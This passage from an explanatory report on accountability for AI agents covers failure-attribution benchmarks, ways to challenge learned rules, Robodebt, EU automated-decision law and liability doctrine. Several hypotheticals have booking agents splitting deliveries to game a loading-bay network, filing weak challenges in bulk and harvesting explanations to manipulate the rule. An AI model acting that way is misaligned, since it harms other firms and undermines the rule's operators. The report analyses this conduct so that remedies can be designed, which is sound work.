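A pricing habit develops over many rounds, but one mistake can make a job fail. Developers use programs that search the logs to find which agent made the mistake and when, a task they call failure attribution. The goal is usually to find the earliest error whose correction would have made the job succeed.

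*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table. This is the mistake to find, although the failure became visible only at step 19, when the wrong total appeared.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first standard test, called Who&When, from failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Scores have risen a good deal since then:

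| Source | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, machine-generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution*, August 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
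| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | 300 text cases from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Much of the progress comes from organising the log before a model judges it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follow the links back from the failure. On the machine-generated systems, this raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy in finding the step responsible for the failure from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead filters out irrelevant parts of the log.

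The decisive step in a failed run is hard to find partly because it may not look unusual. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' internal representations of the steps in failed runs and found that the decisive steps were hard to distinguish from the rest.

The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution because its creators planted the errors in the runs, so they knew where the trouble started. The source of a naturally occurring error is more open to dispute. In the project by Chen and colleagues, experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement score was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts may reasonably disagree, because they make different assumptions about how the agents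 should have done the job.

The choice of definition also affects which agent gets the blame. Suppose one agent invents an unloading time and a second agent, assigned to check it, lets it through. Under the usual definition, the mistake belongs to the first agent. Chen and colleagues assign it to the checker, because the job could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. An auditor should state which definition a report uses, particularly if the two agents belong to different firms.

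Even the best program on the full Who&When test names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. That error rate is too high to justify a penalty without further evidence, but the program can still help an auditor decide where to look first. The auditor can then test a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning the job from there.

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that small effects from many agents can add up to harm that audits of individual agents miss. When there is no faulty step to correct, the auditor can replay the events with a different rule. If the fish van unloads at 9:35 under the old queue but not until 11:00 under the network, the network contributed to the spoiled fish, even if every booking agent worked properly. The replay gives only an estimate, because the firms might have booked differently under the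 queue, so the auditor should repeat it under several assumptions about their bookings.

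## Challenging the rule or a decision under it

Even if an auditor establishes that the network delayed the fish van, the finding helps the fish firm only if someone with the power to act on it has to consider the firm's complaint. What the firm must prove depends on whether it disputes the facts, how the landlord applied the rule, or the rule itself.

### Three kinds of challenge

Suppose a parcel firm is charged $35 because its van stayed 52 minutes, exceeding the 45-minute limit, according to the sensor log, but its driver insists that he left after 44. This dispute is about facts, and because the rule is written, the firm knows which facts matter. It needs the sensor log and some evidence of its own, such as the van's GPS record.

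Under a learned rule, the firm must first find out which facts the network used. Suppose the network put a furniture van last, and the log lists the van's unloading time as 70 minutes instead of 40. Even if the firm proves the mistake, nobody can tell from the weights whether it affected the van's place in the queue. The landlord has to run the network again with the correct figure and see whether the van moves up.

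A firm can also accept the facts and argue that the landlord misapplied the rule. It can do this without help under a written queue rule, because if the fish van arrived third and unloaded fifth, somebody broke the rule. A vaguely worded rule leaves more room for argument, for example over whether 52 minutes is "unreasonably long" when nobody else is waiting.

A firm has far fewer grounds for challenging a decision when the rule is a network rather than written text, because there is no text to misread and the rule requires whatever the network outputs. The firm can still object that the landlord ran an old version, fed it garbled inputs or let an attendant override the result. To prove any of this, the firm needs the saved files and someone to rerun them, so it depends on the auditor.

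Finally, the facts may be right and the rule correctly applied, but the rule may be bad. A firm that dislikes the 45-minute limit can propose 60 minutes for heavy goods, and everyone at the bay can discuss the proposal. A firm that dislikes a learned rule has to attack whatever produced it:

- **The objective.** Minimising total waiting time treats an hour's delay for one van as no worse than a minute's delay for each of 60 vans.
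- **The training data.** The landlord may have recorded only the firms that use the bay most.
- **The simulation.** If the simulated vans never gave up and drove away, long waits would have looked less harmful than they are.

To make these arguments, the firm needs the objective, a description of the data and the simulated firms, and the waiting times for each type of van, but not the rule's weights.

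At first, the firm often can't tell which kind of complaint it has, because a three-hour wait could come from a mistyped cargo entry, an outdated file or an objective that puts sofas last. A fair procedure would therefore let the firm complain about the wait and require the landlord to find the cause.

### Robodebt

People can be harmed by a rule even when they can read it, as happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered much longer periods. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

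In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total. She is out of work for the other half and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 in that fortnight. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
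|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight out of work | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Correct benefit on that income | $550 | $125 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of $5,525. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits.

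The formula was very easy to understand, and anyone who could divide by 26 could have found this error. The harm came from how the department used the result. Recipients had to prove that they had not earned the money in the fortnights when they claimed a benefit, often with payslips that were several years old. If they couldn't, the department could use the averaged figure without proving that it was correct for those fortnights.

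According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people.

Some recipients challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income.

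The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

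The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the department's averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Its report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also criticises two watchdogs, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable". The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

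The formula's readability did help critics, who could demonstrate its fault with simple arithmetic. If a neural network had produced the same debts, they would have had to work from a large sample of cases. But critics who understood the formula still couldn't make the department stop using it, and those affected had to disprove its results one by one.

### What European law requires

European law gives individuals stronger rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest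 the decision.

Companies might try to avoid these duties by having one firm compute a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

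The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, since the lender often can't explain the score and the agency would not have to. If the landlord bought reliability scores for self-employed drivers and the attendant almost always followed them, the company that sold the scores could have duties to those drivers too.

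As the law firm Arthur Cox points out, the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a company must explain. That question reached the court after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet did not provide it.

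A company's explanation of a decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's press release on *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The court held that a complex formula is not enough by itself, because the person may not be able to follow it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It could do this by explaining how much the result would have changed if that data had been different.

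According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give it to the court or the data protection authority, which examines it in private and decides how much the customer may see. A landlord could adopt the same procedure for a network that a supplier wants to keep secret.

These judgments help most with disputes about facts. A customer who learns that the company recorded an old unpaid bill can prove that she paid it. If she thinks the scoring method is unfair to everyone who has recently moved house, the explanation gives her an argument, but contesting the decision about her doesn't change the method. She would have to persuade a regulator or a court to make the company change it.

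The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality.

Member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing text. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its exceptions. It also clarifies, as does a June draft (Council of the EU, 2026), that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier for companies to use.

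None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October but can't begin talks until the European Parliament has one too. Parliament should have its position in February, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until an agreed text takes effect, the existing Article 22 and both judgments continue to apply.

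### When the affected party is a firm

The furniture company can't use any of these rights because the GDPR protects people, not companies, and its booking agent has no rights of its own. A self-employed driver is a person and might be able to use Article 22, but only against a decision that affects them significantly. Being excluded from the bay for a month might qualify, but a 20-minute wait almost certainly wouldn't.

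The EU's platform-to-business regulation gives firms some similar rights, but only against online platforms through which they offer goods or services to consumers. A platform that suspends a seller must give reasons, and larger platforms must have an internal complaints system. These rules could matter in a marketplace where shopping agents choose among sellers. They don't cover the loading bay, because no firm there is selling to consumers through the landlord.

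Even these rights may shrink under the April compromise that the Council of the EU describes. The rules on suspensions and complaints would last until the end of 2032, while those on terms and conditions and on ranking would stay indefinitely. The articles on mediation and on lawsuits by trade associations would end as soon as the package took effect. Losing the article on lawsuits would make a bad rule harder to challenge, since a small seller is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit over a ranking formula that affects thousands of others.

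For most dealings between firms' agents, the right to challenge a decision therefore has to come from the contract. The delivery firms should ask for a challenge procedure before they agree to use the bay, because afterwards they may have little to bargain with.

### Building the procedure into the rule

When designers write or train a rule, they can also plan how people will challenge it, an approach called contestability by design. Suppose the landlord's network gives the furniture van an 11:20 slot instead of the requested 8:50.

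The system should first send the decision, the version of the rule and the deadline for complaints to both the firm's agent and a person at the firm. An agent told to find a slot may just accept 11:20, and its owner might not notice for months that furniture always goes last.

The firm also needs reasons it can use. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the inputs would have changed the result, such as "With an unloading time of 25 minutes instead of 40, your van would have entered at 9:10." The landlord can produce one by rerunning the network with different values, without understanding its weights. If the van needs only 25 minutes, the firm has found a factual error. If it does need 40, the firm now knows what the network penalises and can use this to argue against the objective.

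But counterfactual explanations have drawbacks. The one above also shows a dishonest firm which figure to enter next time, so the landlord would have to compare declared times with the sensor records. An explanation can be true but useless, such as "You would have entered earlier if fewer vans had come." An explanation that depends on another van's cargo may reveal a rival's business. Designers therefore have to decide which inputs an explanation may mention.

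Whoever decides the challenge needs the records, enough time to read them and the power to overturn the result, and should not be the person who chose the objective. A language model could handle simple factual disputes, such as whether the departure time in the log matches the GPS record. But if the agent that made the error uses the same model, the error may be repeated. A human should at least hear the appeal.

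The procedure must also settle whether a decision takes effect while it is being challenged. A $35 charge can wait for the outcome, and so can a month's exclusion unless the van is dangerous. Without that delay, the firm might serve the whole exclusion before winning its challenge. Suspending one decision is much less disruptive than an emergency stop. The 8:50 slot will have passed before anyone reviews the decision, so the only possible remedies are compensation or priority on another day.

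Finally, when a challenge reveals a fault that could affect others, the landlord should search past decisions for the same fault and correct them without waiting for more complaints. Robodebt lacked this step. If a program misread the unloading times of all vans over 7.5 tonnes, the landlord can rerun every booking by such a van with the correct figures. If the fault is a bad objective, the landlord has to retrain the network or put a written limit on it. A clause could require a public review of the rule after three successful challenges with the same cause, so that nobody can keep settling cases one at a time without examining the rule.

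There is little evidence on how well procedures for challenging a rule or decision work among AI agents. Neither POLIS nor the Cournot experiment gave agents a way to show that a refusal or a fine was wrong. Koster's players preferred the formula they understood, but that doesn't show whether people could get its mistakes corrected.

The landlord could test a procedure by planting errors in a trial. Suppose the trial contains 50 wrong charges among several hundred correct ones. If the firms' agents dispute 30 of the 50 and the reviewer cancels 24 of those, the procedure has corrected 48 per cent of the errors. The agents missed 20 of the 26 remaining errors, so clearer notices would help more than a better reviewer. The landlord should also count the correct charges that the reviewer cancelled by mistake.

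### Disputes over agents' purchases

The dispute arrangements that companies introduced in 2026 mostly concern shopping and deal mainly with evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. A bank that can see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised can't tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind.

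An open standard called the Legal Context Protocol is meant to create the missing record. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), it logs the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. A customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not necessarily a non-refundable hotel. If the log shows that the agent accepted a no-refund clause without asking, the customer at least knows which decision to challenge.

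On 25 November, Shopify announced that it now gives merchants more evidence to use in chargebacks on orders placed by agents (PYMNTS, *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks*, 2026). In a chargeback, a customer disputes a card payment and the bank may take the money back from the merchant. Chargebacks existed long before AI agents, and they have two of the features described above, since a party outside the sale decides the dispute and can reverse the payment.

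A chargeback is much less useful against a bad rule. It can return the price of a hotel room, but it can't change how a marketplace ranks hotels or how two agents negotiate. Better evidence for merchants may leave customers worse off if customers can't get equally good records from their own agents. Under Robodebt, the outcome often depended on whether people had kept their payslips.

### Cost, delay and challenges in bulk

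Reviewing complaints costs money. The bay handles 1,800 bookings a month. If firms challenge 2 per cent of them and each review takes an attendant 20 minutes at $30 an hour, the landlord pays $360 a month for 36 reviews. This is affordable as long as firms challenge only a few decisions.

Software agents have little reason not to file weak challenges. Suppose a better slot is worth $20 to a firm and a weak challenge has a 3 per cent chance of success. The challenge is worth 60 cents on average, so an agent that can file one for a cent should do so every time. If agents challenged half of all bookings, the attendant would face 900 reviews a month, which would take 300 hours and cost $9,000, and honest complaints would have to wait in the same queue.

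A deposit that the firm loses if its challenge fails would discourage this. With a $2 deposit, a challenge with probability p of success is worthwhile only if 20p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p must be above about 9 per cent. But the same deposit would rule out nearly all small claims. The x402 payments that Hwang counted averaged 32 cents, and a customer would need to be at least 86 per cent sure of winning to risk $2 to recover that amount. For such small payments, it makes more sense to let customers combine their claims, or to have an auditor check a random sample and refund everyone affected by the same error.

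Agents can also misuse challenges. A parcel firm might dispute a rival's slot just to delay its van, so a challenge shouldn't suspend anyone else's booking. A firm could also file hundreds of complaints to collect counterfactual explanations and use them to work out how to manipulate the network. The landlord can limit explanations to bookings the firm actually made and cap how many it can request each week.

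European lawmakers face a similar problem with requests for personal data. The GDPR already lets a company charge a reasonable fee for excessive requests or refuse them. In the June draft, the Council of the EU proposes that repeated requests should not automatically count as excessive, although they may indicate abusive intent. One example of abuse is offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. A landlord could apply the same test to a firm that files 200 complaints and then offers to drop them for a permanent 8:50 slot.

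A large number of challenges can also be a sign that the rule is bad. If 400 bookings lead to the same complaint about furniture vans, the landlord can group the complaints and answer them once, which takes far less work than 400 reviews. If Australia's government had treated the objections to income averaging as one complaint about one formula, it could have stopped the scheme years earlier.

Delay is harder to avoid under a learned rule, since retraining and testing a network may take weeks. In the meantime, the landlord could add a written limit, such as the 60-minute cap on waiting. Arguments at the bay can also cause delay. If the bay stands empty for ten minutes while an attendant hears one, three waiting vans lose half an hour between them. The landlord should let the next van in and hear the argument afterwards, even though the firm that was right may then have to accept money as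 the remedy.

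## Deciding who answers when the rule fails

A firm that accepts money as a remedy needs to know who owes it the money. In the loading bay case, that could be the landlord, the company that trained the network, the firms whose agents took the slots, or the person who chose the objective. Each could plausibly argue that someone else should pay.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines could leave nobody to blame. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this was unfair when the machine learns, because neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society would then have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

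The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict. The engineers of ACAS X could estimate how many near-collisions would remain, even though they could not list the advisory for each of its billions of states. Negligence law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not how it would come about. The landlord can predict that minimising total waiting time will delay vans that unload slowly, without knowing which van will go in at 8:50. That leaves a gap in responsibility only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

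Many of Matthias's critics base blame on the decision to deploy. They argue that anyone who puts an unpredictable machine to work knows it is unpredictable, and deserves blame if doing so was careless. This argument works well against a landlord who skipped the tests, but less well when deployment was sensible. ACAS X causes a few near-collisions while preventing many more, so an airline that installs it has done nothing wrong, even if the system later causes a near-collision involving one of its aircraft.

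Strict liability covers such cases by making someone pay whether or not they were careless, as keepers of wild animals have long had to do. It settles who compensates the victim, but accountability also includes giving an explanation, which the victim may want, and preventing the next failure. A landlord who pays every claim promptly but never examines the network can't explain what went wrong or stop it from happening again.

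Lawyers also reply that courts already know how to deal with agents that have no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that much of the law makes liability depend on intent, so a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. They recommend objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, so that no one has to look for intent in the software. The people who design, deploy and use the program remain responsible.

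*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

Both approaches still need a human or a company to be ultimately responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on how the law has handled this with other nonhuman entities. For two thousand years, the law has granted legal personality to associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no such person, and Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood would not provide one.

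### One failure and four defendants

Suppose a consultant advises the landlord to minimise total waiting time, and the landlord buys a network that a software company has trained for that objective. In its third month, the booking agents of two parcel firms learn that short bookings get in sooner, and they start splitting each 20-minute delivery into four five-minute bookings. The furniture firm's vans now wait three hours on average, and in one month the firm loses $60,000 in cancelled deliveries. Different developers built the two parcel agents, and neither broke any rule of the bay.

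The furniture firm would start with the landlord, because the two have a contract. If the contract promises a slot within two hours, the firm only has to prove that it didn't get one, however the network works. If the contract promises access "subject to availability", the firm may have to argue negligence, and courts in many countries seldom award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial.

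If the firm overcomes that obstacle, it must show that the landlord was careless. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Say a written 60-minute cap on waiting would have cost $2,000 to add and test. If the chance of a $60,000 loss was 10 per cent, the expected loss was $6,000, so leaving out the cap was careless. If the chance was 2 per cent, the expected loss was only $1,200, so the landlord has a defence.

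With a new network, the two sides could argue about that percentage for days, but the landlord's defence gets weaker every week. Once the records have shown furniture vans waiting three hours for most of a month, the harm is no longer a surprise, and a landlord who leaves the network running has chosen to accept it.

The software company delivered what the landlord ordered, since the network reduced total waiting time. The furniture firm could argue that a competent developer would have tested the network against agents that adapt. But the firm has no contract with the software company, and product liability law mostly covers injuries and damaged property. The landlord is more likely to pay the firm first and then claim from the software company under the supply contract. If that contract caps liability at the $15,000 licence fee, the landlord pays anything above that amount.

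The parcel firms are poor targets for a claim, because a business that gets ahead of a competitor within the rules generally owes that competitor nothing, even if an agent found the tactic and no human at the firm approved it. The case would be different if the agents had understated their unloading times or the two firms had agreed to squeeze out the furniture vans.

The consultant made the choice that put furniture last, and could have foreseen that result with a simple hand calculation. Yet a consultant usually owes a duty of care to the client and not to the client's customers. If an employee of the landlord had chosen the objective instead, the landlord would normally be liable for the employee's choice. The person whose decision did most to cause the loss may therefore be the least likely to face a claim from the furniture firm.

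### The same failure under a written rule

Suppose the landlord had no network and had instead written the rule "The van with the shortest booked unloading time goes next." The parcel agents would split their deliveries in the same way, and the furniture firm would lose the same $60,000.

Foreseeability is much easier to prove because the sentence puts long jobs last, so the landlord can't plausibly claim to be surprised. But the furniture firm could have read the sentence too, and the landlord will argue that the firm accepted the risk when it signed. The firm would have a better answer to that argument if the rule were a network nobody could read.

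To prove that the written rule was defective, the firm can point out that it sets no maximum wait and give the court a better wording to compare it with. To prove that a network was defective, the firm would have to show a pattern across hundreds of bookings and demonstrate a workable alternative, such as the same network with a 60-minute cap.

Proving causation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under some other rule. Suppose the firm lost $60,000 in the month, and a replay shows that it would have lost $10,000 even if vans had unloaded in order of arrival, because the street was busy. By that comparison, the rule cost it $50,000. If the replay instead keeps the written rule and adds a cap, the firm loses $18,000, so the missing cap cost it $42,000. The parties will dispute which comparison is right, whether the rule is learned or hand-written. With a network,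 an expert who wants to test a different objective must also retrain it. Several training runs might give figures from $35,000 to $48,000, and the court would have to choose within that range.

A learned rule can help the claimant in one respect, because training leaves documents behind. If a test report from before the launch shows furniture waits tripling in simulation, the claimant has written proof that the developer knew. A clause drafted in an afternoon seldom has such records. Developers might test less in order to know less, which is why courts also consider what a reasonable developer would have found out.

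These differences depend largely on whether people can read the rule. The furniture firm would have most of the same trouble with forty thousand lines of old dispatch code as with a network, even though people wrote every line. But the rule's origin does change whose knowledge a court can examine, because somebody once decided what each line of code should do.

### Whose knowledge counts

The best-known judgment on that point is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its prices using a program that copied them from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it lost access to outside prices and orders on the exchange became scarce. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically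 bought ether for them at the best price available.

The best price available was 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market rate was about 0.04. It came from a trading firm called B2C2, which had programmed its software to offer ether at that price whenever there were too few orders to work from. In 13 trades, the two customers bought about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

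Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had exploited the mistake. The doctrine Quoine relied on required that B2C2 knew about the mistake, or at least had reason to know. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place.

The majority of the court asked whether the programmer had written the code knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not. He had added the price mainly so that the software always had a number to work with, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The customers' mistake also concerned how the exchange would function, not a term of their contract with B2C2. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance, one of the five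 judges, dissented.

The majority tied this approach to deterministic programs. Daley (2019) quotes the trial judge's reason, that such programs "have no mind of their own". The appeal judgment describes a deterministic program both as one that always gives the same output for the same input and as one that does exactly what someone programmed it to do. B2C2's code fits both descriptions, but learned code can fit only the first. A trained network with fixed weights and no random element always gives the same output for the same input, although nobody programmed that output.

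*Quoine* therefore leaves open whose knowledge counts when a trained model sets the price. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test, and the law firm Kingsley Napley sees a similar problem when many programmers wrote the code. A court could instead consider the knowledge of whoever chose the objective and the training data. A trader who rewards a policy only for profit, and trains it against simulated rivals that sometimes misprice, has good reason to expect it to learn to exploit mistakes.

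Part of the judgment carries over more easily. The relevant period runs from when the code is written to when the contract is made, so what the person running the program learns in between also counts. If B2C2's staff had noticed that their software was profiting from a fault and had left it on, the court could have counted that against them. An operator would need to know what the program was doing, but not understand why. The same reasoning would apply to a landlord who has watched the furniture vans wait for a month.

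English courts had not faced the issue when SCL wrote. SCL quotes the UK Supreme Court as saying that judges, who are used to finding the governing mind of a corporation, will "no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

### When token holders set the rule

B2C2's programmer was easy to find because he was a director of the company, and he gave evidence at the trial. A smart contract may have no company behind it, only a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose token holders vote on the code. American courts have so far been unwilling to accept the absence of a company as a means of avoiding liability.

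Ooki DAO controlled software for trading with borrowed money. The software's founders had run it through a company until 2021, when they handed control to token holders. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. A federal judge in California accepted this form of delivery and held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody came forward to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

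The judgment is weak authority because nobody defended the case, and it did not settle whether individual voters had to pay. Customers who had lost money when a hacker attacked the same project raised that question in *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*. In March 2023, another federal court in California let them argue that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, which would make each of them personally liable for all of its debts.

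*Samuels v Lido DAO* took this further in November 2024. A man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four of its investors. The judge found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners in it because of their part in running it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not make anybody liable.

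If the firms at the bay voted on its time limit with tokens, they might likewise legally count as partners, and the furniture firm could then demand its whole $50,000 from any one of them. They could avoid this by forming a company to run the bay. Since July 2024, Wyoming has also let groups of at least 100 members form a nonprofit association that protects them from personal liability, though few loading bays are shared by that many firms. Either a company or an association would give a court a named body to deal with, as Rajagopalan's officeholders do for corporations and rivers.

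### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody proves the manufacturer was at fault. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet.

Suppose the network calls two vans into the bay at once and one of them crushes an attendant's foot. The attendant can claim from the company that made the network. He must prove that a defect in the network caused his injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. So a developer who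 knows that rival firms' booking agents will use the network can't test it only in isolation.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once the attendant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. This matters most to people injured by a learned rule, but it would help just as much against unreadable dispatch code.

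A landlord who retrains the network may take on the manufacturer's liability, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into use takes on that liability. The directive does not treat mere information, such as a time limit written on a sign, as a product, but it does treat software that enforces the limit as one.

Manufacturers keep a defence that resembles the gap Matthias described. They can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the state of knowledge in general, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

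None of this helps the furniture firm, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Lost business is outside the directive. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Rules of interaction usually harm firms through delay, exclusion or bad prices, which remain matters for contracts and national law.

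### Blaming the agent

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that others were at fault.

In the furniture case, the software company therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the network had taught itself to favour short bookings. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen agents splitting their deliveries. AB 316 rejects Matthias's conclusion, but a defendant can still use his premise of unpredictability to argue a lack of foreseeability.

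Elsewhere, authorities have mostly reached the same position by applying existing law. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave a wrong answer about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer. In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an opinion column of October 2026, that consumer protection liability covers the acts of a company's autonomous agents, but doubts that criminal hacking laws extend as far.

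In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, compares an agent to an employee. A business is responsible for what either does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

That authority belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), together with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 the four published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents that shop or book on someone's behalf. They followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. These documents explain duties that firms already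 have and do not create a new right to compensation.

Comparing an agent to an employee works well when a shop's agent misleads a customer. The comparison is less useful at the bay. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, so a claimant still has to identify a wrong, and the parcel firms' agents did nothing that would have been unlawful for an employee.

### Enforcement against pricing software

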